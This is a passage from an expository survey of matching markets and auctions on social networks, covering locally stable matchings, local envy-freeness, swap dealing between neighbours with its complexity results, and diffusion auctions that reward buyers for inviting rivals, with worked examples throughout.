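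If Dev and City know each other, City ranks Dev above Eva in step 1, and Eva goes on to Valley. If they don't, City first takes Eva, but Dev then gets his second chance and moves ahead of her. In both cases, the method finds the larger matching.

The result is socially stable because a hospital never turns down a doctor it knows for one it likes less. It is also more than half the size of the largest socially stable matching. Suppose instead that the result matches only doctor P with hospital H, while the largest matching has P at hospital K and doctor Q at H. The result then leaves Q and K unmatched. K never received an application, so P never got that far down his list. He must therefore prefer H to K, and he never needed a second chance. Q did get one, but H still kept P. Since P had no second chance, H can have done this only if it knows P and likes him better than Q. But then P and H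 would upset the largest matching, so it could not be socially stable. Any other shortfall is at most a third of the largest size.

If the unique games conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more than two-thirds. The conjecture, which is unproven, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Hoefer and Wagner proved the same limit for the largest locally stable matching, where a simple method guarantees only half.

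*Matching Dynamics with Constraints* (Hoefer and Wagner, 2014) shows that when acquaintances stay fixed as matches form and break, a market can always reach some socially stable matching in a short sequence of steps, without an organiser. But it is NP-hard to decide whether the market can reach a particular socially stable matching, so there is little reason to expect it to find the largest one by itself.

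### Envy among acquaintances

In school admissions, a student has justified envy toward another if she prefers the other's school to her own and that school ranks her above the other student. Justified envy is usually taken as a sign of unfairness. Takeshima, Kimura and colleagues (2025), in *A New Relaxation of Fairness in Two-Sided Matching Respecting Acquaintance Relationships*, assume that students mind this less when the other student is a stranger. They call a matching locally envy-free if no student has justified envy toward someone she knows.

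Local envy-freeness is the same as local stability if each school has one place, but weaker if schools have more. Under local stability, a student who has a friend at a school can take the place of anyone there whom the school ranks below her, while local envy-freeness compares her only with the friend.

The aim is to allow better results for the students. DA can rule out a swap that would benefit two students because it would give a third student justified envy. In the next example, Milan knows Lena and Nora, who don't know each other. Three schools have one place each. Lena and Nora prefer East, then West, then Hill. Milan prefers West, then East, then Hill. The example covers two towns, where the schools rank the students differently.

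| School | Ranking in town 1 | Ranking in town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| East | Milan, Lena, Nora | Milan, Nora, Lena |
| West | Lena, Nora, Milan | Lena, Milan, Nora |
| Hill | Lena, Milan, Nora | Lena, Milan, Nora |

When the students propose, DA sends Lena to West, Milan to East and Nora to Hill in both towns. Lena and Milan would like to swap. In town 2 they can, because although East ranks Nora above Lena, Nora doesn't know Lena. In town 1 they can't, because West ranks Nora above Milan and Nora knows Milan.

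Town 1, which is Takeshima and colleagues' own example, has no other solution either. Somebody has to go to Hill. If it is Milan, he envies whoever is at East, where he ranks first. If it is Lena, the other two must get their first choices, since otherwise they would swap. That puts Milan at West, where Lena ranks first, so she envies him. If it is Nora, efficiency requires the swap. So local envy-freeness can conflict with efficiency, which here counts only the students, even when the network is a line of three people.

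The problem is West's ranking, which in town 1 puts Lena first, Nora second and Milan last. If the three lived along a road in the order Lena, Milan, Nora, and schools preferred students who live nearby, no school would rank both ends above the middle. Takeshima and colleagues call a school's ranking single-peaked on a network if the students above any cutoff in the ranking form a connected group. They prove that some matching is both efficient and locally envy-free if the network is a tree (connected, with no closed loops) and every school's ranking is single-peaked on it.

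Under these conditions, a school can rank at most one of a student's acquaintances above her. If it ranked two of them above her, they would have to be connected without her, which would make a loop. First, any student whose favourite remaining school ranks her above all her acquaintances who are still waiting gets a place there. If there is no such student, each one points at the single waiting acquaintance who ranks above her at her favourite remaining school. Because a tree has no loops, following these arrows must lead to two students who point at each other. Both get their favourites. Neither envies the other, and nobody else they know has a better claim to either place. The result is efficient because each student takes the best school left when her turn comes. In town 2, Lena and Milan point at each other, which produces the swap.

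A single loop can undo this. If Lena and Nora also knew each other, everyone would know everyone, and for some rankings no matching would be both efficient and fair, as is the case without a network. Even on a line with single-peaked rankings, no procedure is at once efficient, locally envy-free and strategy-proof for the students (so that none of them can gain by misreporting their ranking).

An organiser who needs students to report their preferences truthfully can let them choose schools in a fixed order. If the network of acquaintances is a tree, the order can start at the ends of the branches, so that each student has at most one acquaintance still waiting when they choose. This method is efficient and strategy-proof whatever the schools' rankings are, and at most one acquaintance can justifiably envy any given student.

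Takeshima and colleagues also show that some classical results no longer hold. Whenever at least two students are strangers, there are rankings for which no locally envy-free matching is best for all students, for the same reason as with Ben and Cleo. The rural hospitals theorem also fails. On a line of three students, one efficient and locally envy-free matching places two students and another places all three.

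### Whether strangers stay strangers

All these models assume that people who don't know each other either cannot find each other or don't mind. This is clearly too strong for jobs. In the studies that Arcaute and Vassilvitskii cite, more than a third of managers and up to two-fifths of textile workers found work other than through people they knew. Friends may also keep quiet about a good job, and field experiments have since tested this. Askalidis, Immorlica and Pountourakis point to American sports drafts, where unstable matchings seem to last. But the rules of those drafts forbid players and teams to make their own deals, so the drafts are little evidence about strangers.

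Arcaute and Vassilvitskii consider a version of their model in which people on both sides may know each other. They prove that local stability is equivalent to ordinary stability for all preferences only if everyone on one side directly knows everyone on the other. If even one pair are strangers, there are preferences for which some locally stable matching leaves both of them unmatched, although they would like to be matched with each other.

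One new acquaintance can be enough to upset a matching. If Eva gets to know somebody at City, she will move there, Dev will lose his post, and Valley will lose its doctor. An organiser who uses the larger matching assumes that this won't happen and that he knows who knows whom. An online platform can record which members have messaged each other, but not whom they have met elsewhere. A stable matching may place fewer people, but it is socially stable and locally stable in every network, so the organiser doesn't need to know who knows whom, and new acquaintances can't upset it.

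For schools, the assumption is milder, because students only have to care less about strangers. Still, in one of Takeshima and colleagues' examples, five students are in a line, and the fourth gets her second choice instead of the first choice that DA would have given her. Her place at the first-choice school goes to the first student, whom that school ranks last. The two don't know each other, so this doesn't count as local envy. But she could feel unfairly treated without knowing who has her place, if she learned that the school had admitted somebody it ranked below her.

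## Swapping items only with neighbours, 2015 to 2022

Many people trade what they have without any organiser. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* describes social housing tenants in the United Kingdom who swap homes with their landlords' consent, and public employees in Turkey who swap posts in different places within the same institution. Two people who meet can agree on a swap by themselves. TTC could often give traders something they like better, but somebody would first have to collect everyone's rankings, and a long trading cycle fails if one member drops out.

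### Swapping whenever both gain

Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, studied a housing market in which pairs of agents meet at random and swap if each prefers the other's item, until no pair wants to swap. The model has no network, so any two agents may meet. Each swap moves two agents up their rankings and nobody down, so with n agents the process ends after at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps.

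A series of swaps can sometimes replace a longer exchange. In the market that introduced TTC, agent 1 wanted agent 2's item b, 2 wanted 3's item c and 3 wanted 1's item a. No two of them would swap, so swaps alone would leave everyone with their own item. But if 3 also likes b better than c, 2 and 3 can swap, and 3 can then trade b to 1 for a, which gives all three their first choice. *On Reachable Assignments in Cycles and Cliques* (Müller and Bentert, 2020) gives an example of this kind.

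In the simulations of Damamme and colleagues with random rankings, about 75 per cent of runs with 10 agents ended in a Pareto efficient allocation, and about 50 per cent with 14. With 30 or more agents, almost none did, but the losses were small. They gave each agent n points for their favourite item, n − 1 for the next, and so on down to 1. Swaps reached more than 90 per cent of the highest possible total on average, while a random allocation would reach roughly half. Allowing three-way exchanges added only about one percentage point. On real rankings, swaps reached about 82 per cent for sushi and 92 per cent for T-shirts. Part of that shortfall comes from people's right to refuse a worse item, because no procedure that respects this right could have exceeded 87 per cent for sushi and 97 per cent for T-shirts.

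The worst-off agent also did better with swaps than under TTC. With random rankings, she got on average an item from the top third of her list. Under TTC, agents leave as soon as they have traded, whereas agents who swap stay in the market and may swap again. This gives people who started with an unpopular item more chances to trade.

The worst-case guarantee is weak. When no pair wants to swap, at least one agent in each pair prefers her own item to the other's. Summing over all pairs gives a total score of at least n(n + 1)/2, about half the highest conceivable total, n². A random allocation scores about as much. Neither TTC nor any other procedure that lets people refuse a worse item can guarantee more. Suppose agent 1 already has her favourite, while each later agent most wants the item of the agent just before her and prefers only earlier agents' items to her own. Then nobody can trade.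 If agent 1 accepted her second choice, the last agent's item, all the others could have their first.

Swaps always end in an efficient allocation if people's rankings are single-peaked. This means that the items have a natural order, as T-shirts do by size, and each person has an ideal item and likes the others less and less on either side of it. Suppose that swaps have stopped, but three people could still gain from a three-way exchange of a small, a medium and a large shirt, in which each prefers the next person's shirt to their own. Since no two of them want to swap, each must like the remaining shirt least, so the medium shirt is somebody's last choice. But nobody with single-peaked rankings likes the medium shirt least of the three, so no such exchange is possible once swaps have stopped. A similar argument rules out longer exchanges. Maudet, Beynier and Rey later found that swaps in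 these markets can always reach the TTC outcome, but cannot always reach every other efficient allocation.

### Three people in a row

*Object Allocation via Swaps along a Social Network* (Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski, 2017) places the agents in a network. It allows only rational swaps, in which two neighbours exchange items and each prefers the item they receive. Links are mutual, and rankings are strict. The smallest interesting network is a line of three agents, where agent 2 knows agents 1 and 3, who don't know each other. The table shows two markets on this line, one where trade stalls and one where the middle agent passes an item between the other two.

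| Market | Agent | Owns | Ranking | Has after swaps | Would have under TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 1 | a | c, a, b | a | c |
| | 2 | b | b first | b | b |
| | 3 | c | a, c, b | c | a |
| Relay | 1 | a | c, b, a | b | c |
| | 2 | b | c, a, b | c | b |
| | 3 | c | a, c, b | a | a |

In the stalled market, 1 and 3 want each other's items but are not neighbours. Neither wants b, and 2 already has her favourite, so no swap takes place. The network therefore prevents 1 and 3 from gaining anything by trading.

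In the relay market, agents 1 and 2 swap first, which gives 1 her second choice, b, and gives 2 item a. Agent 3 wants a, so 2 and 3 swap next. Agent 2 now has c, her first choice, and keeps it, although 1 wanted it too. No other order of swaps is possible, because 3 will not take b. If everyone knew everyone, the result would depend on who met first. If 1 and 3 met first, the result would be the TTC outcome, and if 1 and 2 met first, it would be the same as on the line. Without a link between 1 and 3, only the second outcome is possible.

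Both outcomes in the relay market are Pareto efficient, so the network causes no inefficiency here. Its only effect is that agent 2, rather than agent 1, gets the best item. Agent 1 can't prevent this by refusing to trade with agent 2, since she would then be left with item a.

In the TTC outcome of both markets, agents 1 and 3 exchange items and agent 2 ends up with b, the item she started with. Agent 2 could not have arranged this outcome, whatever the rankings. Each rational swap gives her an item she likes better, so she cannot take part in any swap and still finish with b. Unlike a middleman who trades for money, she can gain only by ending up with a better item.

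### A hub who trades too early

With more agents, whether trade goes well can depend on the order of the swaps. In a star network, one agent (the hub) knows everyone, and the others know only the hub. The following market is a four-agent case of an example by Gourvès and colleagues, with agent 4 as the hub.

| Agent | Owns | Ranking | Has if 4 trades with 3 first | Has if 4 trades with 1, then 2, then 3 |
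|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d, a | a | d |
| 2 | b | a, b | b | a |
| 3 | c | b, a, d, c | d | b |
| 4 | d | c, b, a, d | c | c |

If the hub swaps with 3 first, he gets his favourite item, c, and will never trade again, so 1 and 2 must keep the items they have. If he instead trades for a, then b, then c, everyone gets their first choice.

These rankings are single-peaked when the items are ordered d, a, b, c. If all agents were linked, the outer agents could therefore correct the hasty swap. Agent 3, who now has d, could trade it to 1 for a, and then trade a to 2 for b. On the star, the outer agents are not linked to each other, so the guarantee for single-peaked markets no longer holds.

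Gourvès and colleagues show that the hub can always find an efficient outcome by going through the items he prefers to his own, from least to most preferred, and swapping whenever both sides gain. An outer agent trades at most once, because after that she can only offer an item the hub has already given up. The hub also never accepts an item he likes less than his current one, so if he skips an agent and then gets an item he prefers to hers, he cannot go back to her.

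### Three questions about what swaps can achieve

An observer who knows the network, the rankings and the starting allocation might ask:

1. Can a given agent obtain a given item?
2. Can swaps produce a given allocation of all the items?
3. Which allocation is efficient among those that swaps can produce?

The last question uses a narrower idea of efficiency than before. In the stalled market, swaps can produce only the starting allocation, so that allocation counts as efficient even though agents 1 and 3 would both like to exchange items.

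Gourvès and colleagues answered all three questions for stars, the first two for trees, and the last two for paths, where the network forms a single line. *Object Reachability via Swaps under Strict and Weak Preferences* (Huang and Xiao, 2019) and *Good Things Come to Those Who Swap Objects on Paths* (Bentert, Chen and colleagues, 2019) independently answered the first question for paths, which Gourvès and colleagues had left open. Bentert and colleagues also answered it for cycles, where the agents form a ring, and for complete graphs, where everyone knows everyone. Müller and Bentert answered the second question for cycles and complete graphs. Li, Plaxton and Sinha point out in *Object Allocation Over a Network of Objects* (2021) that the hardness of the third question on complete graphs follows easily from Müller and Bentert's result.

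In the table, "fast" means solvable in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of agents, and "hard" means NP-hard.

| Network | Can an agent obtain an item? | Can swaps produce an allocation? | Finding an efficient allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | fast | fast | fast |
| Path | fast | fast | fast |
| Cycle | fast | fast | not treated in these papers |
| Tree | hard | fast | open |
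| Complete graph | hard | hard | hard |

This case is open even for trees with a single branching point. Li and colleagues listed it as unsolved in 2021, and no later paper seems to have settled it.

### How to search a path

Paths are manageable because an item can move in only one direction. Whoever gives it away gets something better in return and will never take it back.

If the agent who wants the item stands at the end of the path, a single test shows whether it can reach her. The test moves the item straight towards her, one swap at a time, and checks that both agents gain from each swap. Gourvès and colleagues prove that if this fails, no other sequence of swaps can bring her the item. They also use the test to find an efficient allocation. The agent at the end takes the best item that can reach her, the next agent takes the best item that can still reach him, and so on along the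 path.

The case of an agent in the middle is harder, because the items that make room for the one she wants can leave on either side. Suppose four agents stand in a line and own a, b, c and d in that order, and agent 3 wants a. She might first get d from agent 4 and finally swap it with agent 2 for a. Agents 1 and 4 then hold b and c. Either agent 1 has b and agent 4 has c, or b and c have passed each other, so agent 1 has c and agent 4 has b. The two plans need different swaps, and the agents' rankings may allow only one of them, or neither.

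Huang and Xiao's method tries each item that agent 3 could give up in the last swap, which in the example are c and d. Once this item is fixed, everyone whose item lies beyond it can be ignored, and every remaining item has to move. If the last item given up is d, any item that moves left has to cross a, which is moving right. Agents to the left of the crossing hold a before the other item, so they must prefer the other item, while agents to the right hold them in the opposite order and must prefer a. The two items can therefore cross only where this preference flips. The left-moving item stops after the crossing because it has already passed everything else that moves right. Similarly, an item that moves right stops where it crosses d. Each item therefore has at most two possible final places, one on each side of where it starts.

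The remaining problem is to choose left or right for every item, subject to conditions on pairs of items. In the example, b and c must go in opposite directions. This is a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved quickly, although the same kind of problem is NP-hard when the conditions involve three choices at a time. Both groups' methods take time that grows with the fourth power of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents can take ten thousand times as long.

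On a cycle, an item can reach its goal clockwise or anticlockwise, but it still can't turn back. Müller and Bentert use this restriction to test whether swaps can produce a given allocation. Two items may now cross twice, once on each side of the ring, so their method tries every possible first swap and solves a 2-SAT problem for each. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of agents.

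### Why trees are hard

In a tree, only one route connects any two agents, so specifying the final place of every item fixes all the routes. Whenever two neighbours hold items that need to pass each other, they swap. If either neighbour would be worse off after the swap, the allocation cannot be reached. The swaps can happen in any order, so this check is fast.

When we ask whether one agent can obtain one item, the other items may end up anywhere. Gourvès and colleagues show that these free choices can encode a logic puzzle, in which each of several statements can be true or false and a list of conditions must hold. For example, one condition might be that the first statement is true or the third is false.

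The proof uses a tree in which the wanted item has to travel along a row of agents, one for each condition in a logic puzzle. Each agent gives up the wanted item only for something that satisfies the next agent's condition, so the next agent must already have such an item. These items come from side branches, one for each statement in the puzzle. A branch contains two items that stand for "true" and one that stands for "false". If the "false" item leaves first, the agent at the mouth of the branch gets her favourite item in return, so nothing else can leave. If a "true" item leaves first, she gets something she prefers to the "false" item, which then cannot leave. Each branch can therefore release only "true" items or only the "false" item, and the wanted item can reach the end of the row exactly when some choice of true or false for each statement satisfies all the conditions. A fast method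 for swaps on trees would solve all such puzzles quickly, and the puzzles are known to be NP-hard.

The construction depends on the rule that nobody takes back an item they have given away. This rule makes the problem easy on paths, because each item has few places to go. On a tree, it means that the first departure from a branch cannot be undone.

The difficulty comes from the rule that people trade two at a time and only when both gain, not from the network. Bentert and colleagues prove that the question stays NP-hard even if everyone knows everyone and each agent would accept at most three items in place of their own. If each agent would accept at most two, a very fast method works for any network. By contrast, TTC, which allows trading cycles of any length, is easy to compute.

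### Ties, limits and steering

All this assumes that nobody is indifferent between two items. Indifferent agents can do more for others, because they may pass an item along without gaining anything. Suppose that on the line of three, agent 2 likes all items equally, agent 1 prefers c to a, and agent 3 likes a best and is indifferent between b and c. Agent 2 can then swap with 3, with 1, and with 3 again. After these swaps, agents 1 and 3 have exchanged items, and agent 2 has b back.

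However, item b has moved to the right and back, so the rule behind the path method no longer holds. Huang and Xiao prove that with ties it is NP-hard on a path to decide whether an agent can obtain a given item, and also to find an efficient allocation. On a star, the first problem remains easy.

According to Bentert and colleagues, earlier work found that the search is fast in some cases where the sequence may contain only a few swaps or nobody has many neighbours, but several versions stayed hard. Müller and Bentert mention the question of what an agent can count on however the swaps go. In the star market, agent 1 could obtain d, but she is sure only of keeping a. Working out such guarantees is also hard in general.

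Several allocations may be efficient, so anyone directing the swaps has to choose which one to aim for. *Maximum Votes Pareto-Efficient Allocations via Swaps on a Social Network* (Li and Zheng, 2021) proposes looking for the efficient allocation that leaves the most agents better off than when they started.

| Agent | Owns | Ranking | Has if 1 and 2 swap first | Has if 2 and 3 swap first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
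| 1 | a | b, c, a | b | c |
| 2 | b | a, c, b | a | a |
| 3 | c | d, b, c | c | d |
| 4 | d | e, b, d | d | e |
| 5 | e | f, b, e | e | f |
| 6 | f | b, f | f | b |

If agents 1 and 2 swap first, both get their favourite items and trade ends, so only those two gain. If agents 2 and 3 swap first, item b can move along the line to agent 6, each agent who passes it on gets something better in return, and all six gain. Both allocations are efficient, because agent 1 gets b only if agents 3 to 6 gain nothing. She therefore has good reason to swap with agent 2 before agent 3 does, and an organiser who wants all six to gain would have to make her wait.

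Li and Zheng's method for paths divides the path into stretches of consecutive agents who can all gain by swapping among themselves, and picks the non-overlapping stretches that together cover the most agents. They also have a fast method for stars. The problem is NP-hard on trees, and if preferences can include ties, it is NP-hard even on stars and paths.

### When the items are neighbours

The network can connect the items instead of the people. Li, Plaxton and Sinha study agents who can swap only if they currently hold adjacent items. Their motivating example is customers who rent servers in a computer network, but the model also fits offices along a corridor. A swap gives both agents new positions and new neighbours.

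This changes the outcome in the relay market. Suppose a, b and c are houses in a row. Agents 1 and 2 swap as before, so 1 lives in b and 2 in a. Agents 2 and 3 would now like to swap, but a and c are not next to each other. Agent 1 lives next to 3 and wants c, but 3 will not take b, so trade ends with 3 still in c. Agent 2 lost her middle position when she moved house, whereas in the social network she kept her friends and could still trade with 3.

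Li and colleagues get the same answer in their version for every question that researchers had already settled for social networks. Two problems are easier in their version. Their method for deciding who can obtain what on a path takes time that grows with the square of the number of agents instead of the fourth power. They can also find an efficient allocation on trees with one branching point, which is still an open problem for social networks.

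Swaps end in both versions because an agent's liking for an item doesn't depend on what the others hold. When it does, swaps may never end. *Neighborhood Stability in Assignments on Graphs* (2024) considers people who choose seats and care only about who sits next to them. In its example, Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan sit in this order round a table, and any two of them may swap seats. Bob wants to sit by Dan, Cleo by Ann, Dan by Cleo, and Ann by both Bob and Dan. Bob and Cleo swap, and each gets the neighbour they wanted. But Ann has now lost Bob, and Dan has lost Cleo, so Ann and Dan swap too. Everyone then has the same neighbours as at the start, so the swaps repeat.

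More recently, *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges* (2023) extends the study of what exchanges can reach to include fair allocations. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) allows trading cycles of any length, but each agent may receive an item only from owners on her own list, such as her neighbours. TTC still works under this restriction. If each agent ranks every item off her list below the item she owns, the market is an ordinary housing market, so no other allocation that respects the lists makes someone better off than under TTC and nobody worse off.

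However, this guarantee doesn't cover items that change hands more than once. In the relay market, if each agent lists only her own and her neighbours' items, agent 3 can choose only between b and c, and she keeps c. Agents 1 and 2 then exchange a and b, and the procedure stops. With rational swaps, agents 2 and 3 would then trade as well, which brings a to agent 3 and makes both of them better off. Later mechanisms for networks also build on trades between neighbours and have to deal with this difference.

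### What hardness means for people who trade

Traders who swap whenever it helps them never have to solve any of these problems. They stop after at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps, though the result may be poor. The problems matter to someone who wants to predict the result or steer towards a good one. Damamme and colleagues prove that, even without a network, it is NP-hard to decide whether swaps can reach a given total score, or a given score for the worst-off agent. They take this as an argument for short-sighted trading, because even an organiser who knew all the rankings might not be able to plan anything better in a reasonable time.

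That argument is weaker than it sounds, because an NP-hard problem can still have many cases that are quick to solve, and the proofs rely on markets designed to be difficult. A market with a few dozen traders may be easy to plan. However, Bentert and colleagues find that the problem can be hard even if each agent has at most five neighbours and would accept at most three items in place of their own, so a real market is not guaranteed to be easy just because people in it have few friends and want few things. None of these papers measures how often real networks produce hard cases.

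The table of results also doesn't show where trade goes well, because it covers only how hard the questions are for a computer to answer. On a path, all three are easy, but the answer may be that nobody can trade. On a complete graph they are hard, yet Damamme and colleagues' random swaps came within 10 per cent of the best total on average.

The hardness matters more to a trader who thinks ahead. In the star market, agent 3 does badly if she accepts d for c as soon as the hub offers it. If she refuses and insists on b, the hub has to trade with 1 and 2 first, and everyone gets their favourite. But to know this, she has to know the other rankings and work out which items could reach her, which is the hard problem on larger networks. If she is wrong, she may wait for an item that never comes. Gourvès and colleagues assume that people accept every swap that helps them at the time, and leave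 open how such refusals would change the results.

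## Paying people to invite their rivals: the auction model of 2017

When people swap items with their neighbours, an item can move far along a network, because everyone who passes it on gets something better in return. News of a sale spreads less easily, because anyone who passes it on may create a rival for herself. In *Mechanism Design in Social Networks*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2017) asked how a seller could get people to spread the news anyway.

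The 2017 model has one seller with one item, and buyers pay with money. The seller may sell to anyone who turns up, so the network no longer limits who can trade with whom, only who hears of the sale. At first only the seller's neighbours know about it, and everyone else must be invited.

### What buyers can hide

Each buyer knows how much the item is worth to her and who her neighbours are, but the seller knows neither. She makes a bid and invites all, some or none of her neighbours. Only connected buyers take part, and nobody else gets or pays anything. As in a housing market with invitations, strategy-proofness covers both a buyer's bid and her invitations.

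Here too, a buyer can hide links but can't invent them. Takanashi, Kawasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency in Truthful Auctions via a Social Network*, justify this assumption by pointing out that people can pass news only to people they know. A lie about the network can therefore only shrink the market. But the assumption also excludes buyers who make up people who don't exist. Li, Cao and Zhao (2024) extend the model to many sellers in *Double Auction on Diffusion Network* and state that they don't consider fake neighbours.

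Suppose the seller knows A and D, A knows B and E, and B knows C. The item is worth 2 to A, 3 to D, 5 to B, 4 to E and 10 to C.

If everyone knew of the sale, the seller could hold a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. No buyer can gain by bidding untruthfully, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If only A and D take part, D wins and pays 2.

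This auction gives nobody a reason to invite others. Suppose A has told B and E, but C hasn't heard about the sale. B wins at a price of 4 and gains 1. If she tells C, C outbids her and she gains nothing, so she keeps quiet. A had no reason to tell B and E either, since she loses to D without them and to B with them.

### Critical parents and the diffusion critical tree

A seller who wants to pay for invitations has to know whose invitations mattered. A critical parent is an agent whose refusal to invite would cut another agent off from the market. Here A is a critical parent of B, E and C, and B is a critical parent of C. If D also knew B, A would still be a critical parent of E, but not of B or C, because D could invite B, who could then invite C.

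The diffusion critical tree, defined in *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network* (Kawasaki, Barrot and colleagues, 2019), shows these dependencies. The seller is at the top, and each buyer is placed directly below her nearest critical parent, or directly below the seller if she has none. In the example, the tree looks just like the network. With the extra link between D and B, B would be directly below the seller, even though the seller doesn't know her.

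A buyer and everyone below her in the tree form her branch. If she had not joined the sale, no one else in her branch could have joined either, so the highest bid the seller could have received without her is the highest bid outside her branch.

| Buyer | Value | Critical parents | Branch | Highest bid outside the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | A, B, C, E | 3 |
| B | 5 | A | B, C | 4 |
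| C | 10 | A, B | C | 5 |
| D | 3 | none | D | 10 |
| E | 4 | A | E | 10 |

### The information diffusion mechanism

Li and colleagues' rule, the information diffusion mechanism, works in four steps. Write M(i) for the highest bid outside buyer i's branch.

1. Find the highest bidder and list her critical parents in order, starting from the seller's side and ending with the highest bidder herself. The list here is A, B, C.
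2. Go down the list. The item goes to the first buyer who would be the highest bidder if the next buyer's branch were missing. If there is no such buyer, the highest bidder gets it. Without B's branch, E outbids A, so A doesn't get the item. Without C, B has the highest bid, so B wins.
3. The winner pays the highest bid outside her own branch, which for B is M(B) = 4.
4. Each buyer ahead of the winner on the list receives the difference between M for the next buyer and M for herself. A receives M(B) − M(A) = 4 − 3 = 1. Nobody else pays or receives anything.

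The seller collects 4, pays out 1 and keeps 3, compared with 2 from a second-price auction between A and D.

Zhao (2021), in *Mechanism Design Powered by Social Interactions*, explains the rule as a chain of resales. A buys the item for 3, the price at which she just beats D, and resells it to B for 4, the price at which B just beats E. B could resell it to C for 5, but the item is worth at least that much to B, so she keeps it.

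A gets her reward only if she invites both of her neighbours:

| A invites | Winner | Winner pays | A receives | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| only E | E | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| only B | B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B and E | B | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Her reward comes from the competition between B and E, which pushes the price above D's bid. B loses nothing by telling C, because she wins and pays 4 either way.

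Li, Hao and Zhao (2020) give a general account of such rewards in *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions*. Inviting rivals can raise the minimum bid a buyer needs to win. If A invites nobody, she wins with any bid above 3, but once B and E have joined, she needs 4. The reward of 1 makes up for this difference. If the item were worth 3.5 to A, she would beat D and gain 0.5 by inviting nobody, but she would gain 1 by inviting everyone. If it were worth 4.5 to her, she would win and pay 3 whether or not she invited anyone, because a winner pays the minimum she would have needed had she invited nobody.

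### What the seller gains

The payments along the list cancel out, so the seller's revenue is always the value of M for the first buyer on the list, here M(A) = 3. It is never negative and is at least what he would get from a second-price auction among his own neighbours, because all of them except the first buyer are outside her branch.

But the seller gains nothing from competition inside that branch. If he knew only A, he would get nothing, however many people she brought in. *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a minimum price. If buyers' values are independent draws from the same known distribution, the expected revenue of a seller with ρ neighbours is then at least 1 − 1/ρ of the maximum possible in any network of the same size. This lower bound is half the maximum with two neighbours and zero with one.

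### Why the best use is lost

B keeps the item, which is worth only 5 to her, although it is worth 10 to C. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*. The seller knows one buyer, who has no use for the item, and that buyer knows another, who values it at 1. The mechanism gives the item to the first buyer for free.

An older rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, does give the item to the highest bidder. Li and colleagues show that it also makes buyers invite everyone they know, but at the seller's expense. In the example, C would win and pay 5. A and B would each need to bid 10 to beat C. A would have needed only 3 if A had invited nobody, and B only 4 if B had invited nobody. The seller has to pay each of them the difference, 7 to A and 6 to B, and so loses 8 on the sale. If the buyers form a line and only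 the last one wants the item, the seller has to pay everyone else on the line and collects nothing.

Takanashi and colleagues proved that every rule that is strategy-proof, individually rational and efficient sometimes costs the seller money. An example with two buyers shows why. The seller knows only Kim, and Kim knows only Lou. The item is worth 4 to Kim and 10 to Lou.

- If Kim keeps quiet, she is the only bidder, and an efficient rule has to give her the item even if she bids almost nothing. The price can't depend on her bid, or she would choose the cheapest bid. It must therefore be zero, since otherwise she would lose money whenever the item was worth less to her than the price. So she can have the item for free.
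- If she invites Lou, Lou gets the item, and the seller has to compensate Kim. The compensation can't depend on her bid either, as long as she bids less than Lou. It must therefore satisfy even a Kim who values the item at just under 10, so the seller owes her 10.
- Lou's price must be acceptable to a Lou who values the item at just over 4, so Lou pays at most 4. The seller loses 6.

Since Kim can have the item by saying nothing, she is effectively its owner. Zhao points out that the problem then becomes one of trade between a single owner and a single buyer. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when the owner and the buyer each know only their own value, no truthful procedure that both join willingly can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless somebody else contributes money.

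Li, Hao and Zhao reach the same result in another way. They show that VCG earns the seller the most among all efficient rules that keep buyers truthful and willing to take part, so if the seller loses money under VCG, he would lose at least as much under any other such rule.

A designer therefore has to give something up. Takanashi and colleagues propose giving the item to the buyer nearest the seller among those who bid at least a chosen share of the highest bid. Raising the share puts the item to better use but increases the seller's possible loss. Huang and colleagues describe a rule by Jeong and Lee that is efficient and never costs the seller money but gives up truthful bidding. It keeps the payments of the information diffusion mechanism but gives the item to the highest bidder. C would then win and pay 5, and B would receive 5 − 4 = 1. But if B raised her bid to 9, C would pay 9 and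 B would receive 5.

Zhang and colleagues use chance instead. If the highest possible value is 10, their rule gives the item to Lou with probability 0.6 and otherwise to Kim for free. When Lou wins, she pays 7, all of which goes to Kim. On average, the item is worth 7.6 to whoever gets it, up from 4 under the information diffusion mechanism, and the seller doesn't lose money.

Selling several identical units has proved harder. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* that the first two rules for such sales, including the one by Kawasaki, Barrot and colleagues, let some losing buyers win a unit by inviting fewer people.

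### How strong the incentive is

Under the information diffusion mechanism, inviting everyone never leaves a buyer worse off than keeping quiet, but it often brings no gain. D and E have nobody to invite, and B gains nothing by telling C. If D also knew B, A would no longer be B's critical parent. B would still win and pay 4, but the whole payment would go to the seller and none to A. Zhang and colleagues note that critical parents are rare in real social networks, so most people who pass on the news can't expect a reward. Even a small cost of inviting, which the 2017 model leaves out, would give them a reason not to invite anyone.

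Fake accounts are a more direct problem. Suppose A opens a second account, invites it and bids 4.9 from it. B still wins but now pays 4.9, and A receives 1.9 instead of 1. The seller still gets 3, so he may not notice.

Buyers can also collude. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the seller has two neighbours who value the item at 0.1 each, and both know a third buyer, who values it at 1. The third buyer wins and pays 0.1, and the neighbours get nothing. But if one of them stays away, the other becomes the third buyer's critical parent and gets the item for free.

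### Why the remedy needs money

Even where it works, the mechanism relies on compensating people who bring in rivals. Zhao stresses that matching markets usually can't do this. People rank houses or partners without putting a price on them, and a kidney donor can't charge the patient. If an agent loses a house under TTC to a friend she invited, the organiser can't pay her to make up for it.

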